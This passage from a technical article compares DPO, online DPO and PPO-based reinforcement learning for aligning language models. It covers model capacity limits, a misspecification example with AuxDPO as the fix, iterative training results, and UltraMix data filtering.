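If the reward model is right but the policy model can't represent the ideal policy, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the model can represent. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best may not get the most reward. When the policy model can represent the ideal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO avoids the reward model's errors and can recover the ideal policy.

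Shi and colleagues reproduced both cases with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. They also interpret a result in the original DPO paper as an example of the second case, because DPO beat PPO there with a reward model based on GPT-2 Large.

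Model size alone doesn't determine which case applies, since a small reward model was good enough for InstructGPT's largest policy. Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the limited network more often, because its function is harder to learn.

They also compare the two methods on finite data. In a two-token task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the reward model's error can shrink like $k \ln d / n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only like $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. But the reward model gets this rate only with an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which ordinary reward model training doesn't do. The version that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee, no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where the proof of DPO's slower rate applies.

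### A reward that no policy can express

Better coverage and more data don't always help DPO. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with an example in which a policy with a single weight, $\theta$, chooses among three responses. The responses have probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model has $\theta = 0$.

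Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better, so DPO raises $\theta$. This also makes the second response less likely, although it is the best of the three. With $\beta = 2$, the policies are as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
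| Best penalized policy | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.13 |

In this example, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model, even with unlimited comparisons and no labeling errors beyond those the Bradley–Terry model predicts. DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if most comparisons had been between the first two responses. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards finds the solution in the last row regardless of which pairs people compared.

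The reference model produces each response a third of the time, so the example satisfies global coverage with $C = 3$. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, but they also assume that DPO learns an accurate reward. That assumption fails here because no value of $\theta$ gives the rewards 1, 2 and 0. A language model has billions of weights instead of one, but it also has vastly more responses to fit. We can't infer from the example how often this kind of failure occurs in practice.

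The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of every response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so training no longer distorts the policy's weights to fit it. A penalty restricts the numbers to changes in reward that wouldn't alter the best policy.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two variants of DPO, so it could still perform worse than PPO.

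### Fresh responses without PPO

Offline DPO costs much less than PPO, and online DPO gives up part of this saving in return for fresh responses.

The responses used for training can be more or less up to date with the policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes settings that differ in how many training steps pass before the model that writes the responses receives the policy's latest weights. Offline DPO never updates that model, iterative DPO updates it occasionally, and fully online DPO updates it after every step.

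In principle, online DPO can remove most of the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that online DPO's objective approaches that of RLHF as the comparisons come to cover every response, though it inherits the reward model's bias. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that an exact online DPO update, refitted to all the comparisons so far, is equivalent to refitting a reward model and using its best policy. The proof requires matching sets of policies and rewards, and doesn't extend to approximate training. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and reinforcement learning when the policy and reward model are equally limited, but can't always match reinforcement learning when only the policy is limited.

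Results vary across experiments. On Xu's dialogue task, DPO averaged 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 when scored by a separate reward model, so iteration closed about 60% of the gap. When GPT-4 compared the responses directly, iteration cut PPO's lead by a third, from 12 points to 8. On code, most of the gap remained. More recently, online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on Apertus 1.5's tests of instruction following, though the two methods used different prompts and rewards.

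The benefit of iteration may come largely from the reward model. In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that the separate preference model was a key factor in iterative DPO's advantage. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then transfers its judgments to the policy offline. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. This result fits the idea that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, and suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without repeated sampling.

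Another approach uses no reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses on which the policies agree. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy instead of every possible one. The proof assumes that each prompt and response has its own adjustable value, so it doesn't apply to language models, which share weights across prompts and responses.

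### Better pairs for DPO

A team with a limited budget can also keep using offline DPO and improve the training data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score the responses in five public DPO datasets. In four of the datasets, the model scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Not all the other pairs are mislabeled, since two people comparing the same responses also agree only about three-quarters of the time.

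The researchers then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original sets. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| DPO on TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| DPO on pairs filtered by quality and reward | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| DPO on UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

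Filtering alone added only 0.2 points for Llama because it removed too many useful examples of some tasks. Most of the gain came from putting back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning.

UltraMix's gains of 2.1 and 2.5 points over TuluDPO are larger than the 0.7 points that Ivison and colleagues gained by switching to PPO. The models and benchmarks differ, so we can't conclude from these figures that DPO with better data would beat PPO. Djuhera and colleagues didn't train a PPO policy, and the same pairs might also improve PPO's reward model. Their method also needs a reward model to choose the pairs, but only once, before training begins.
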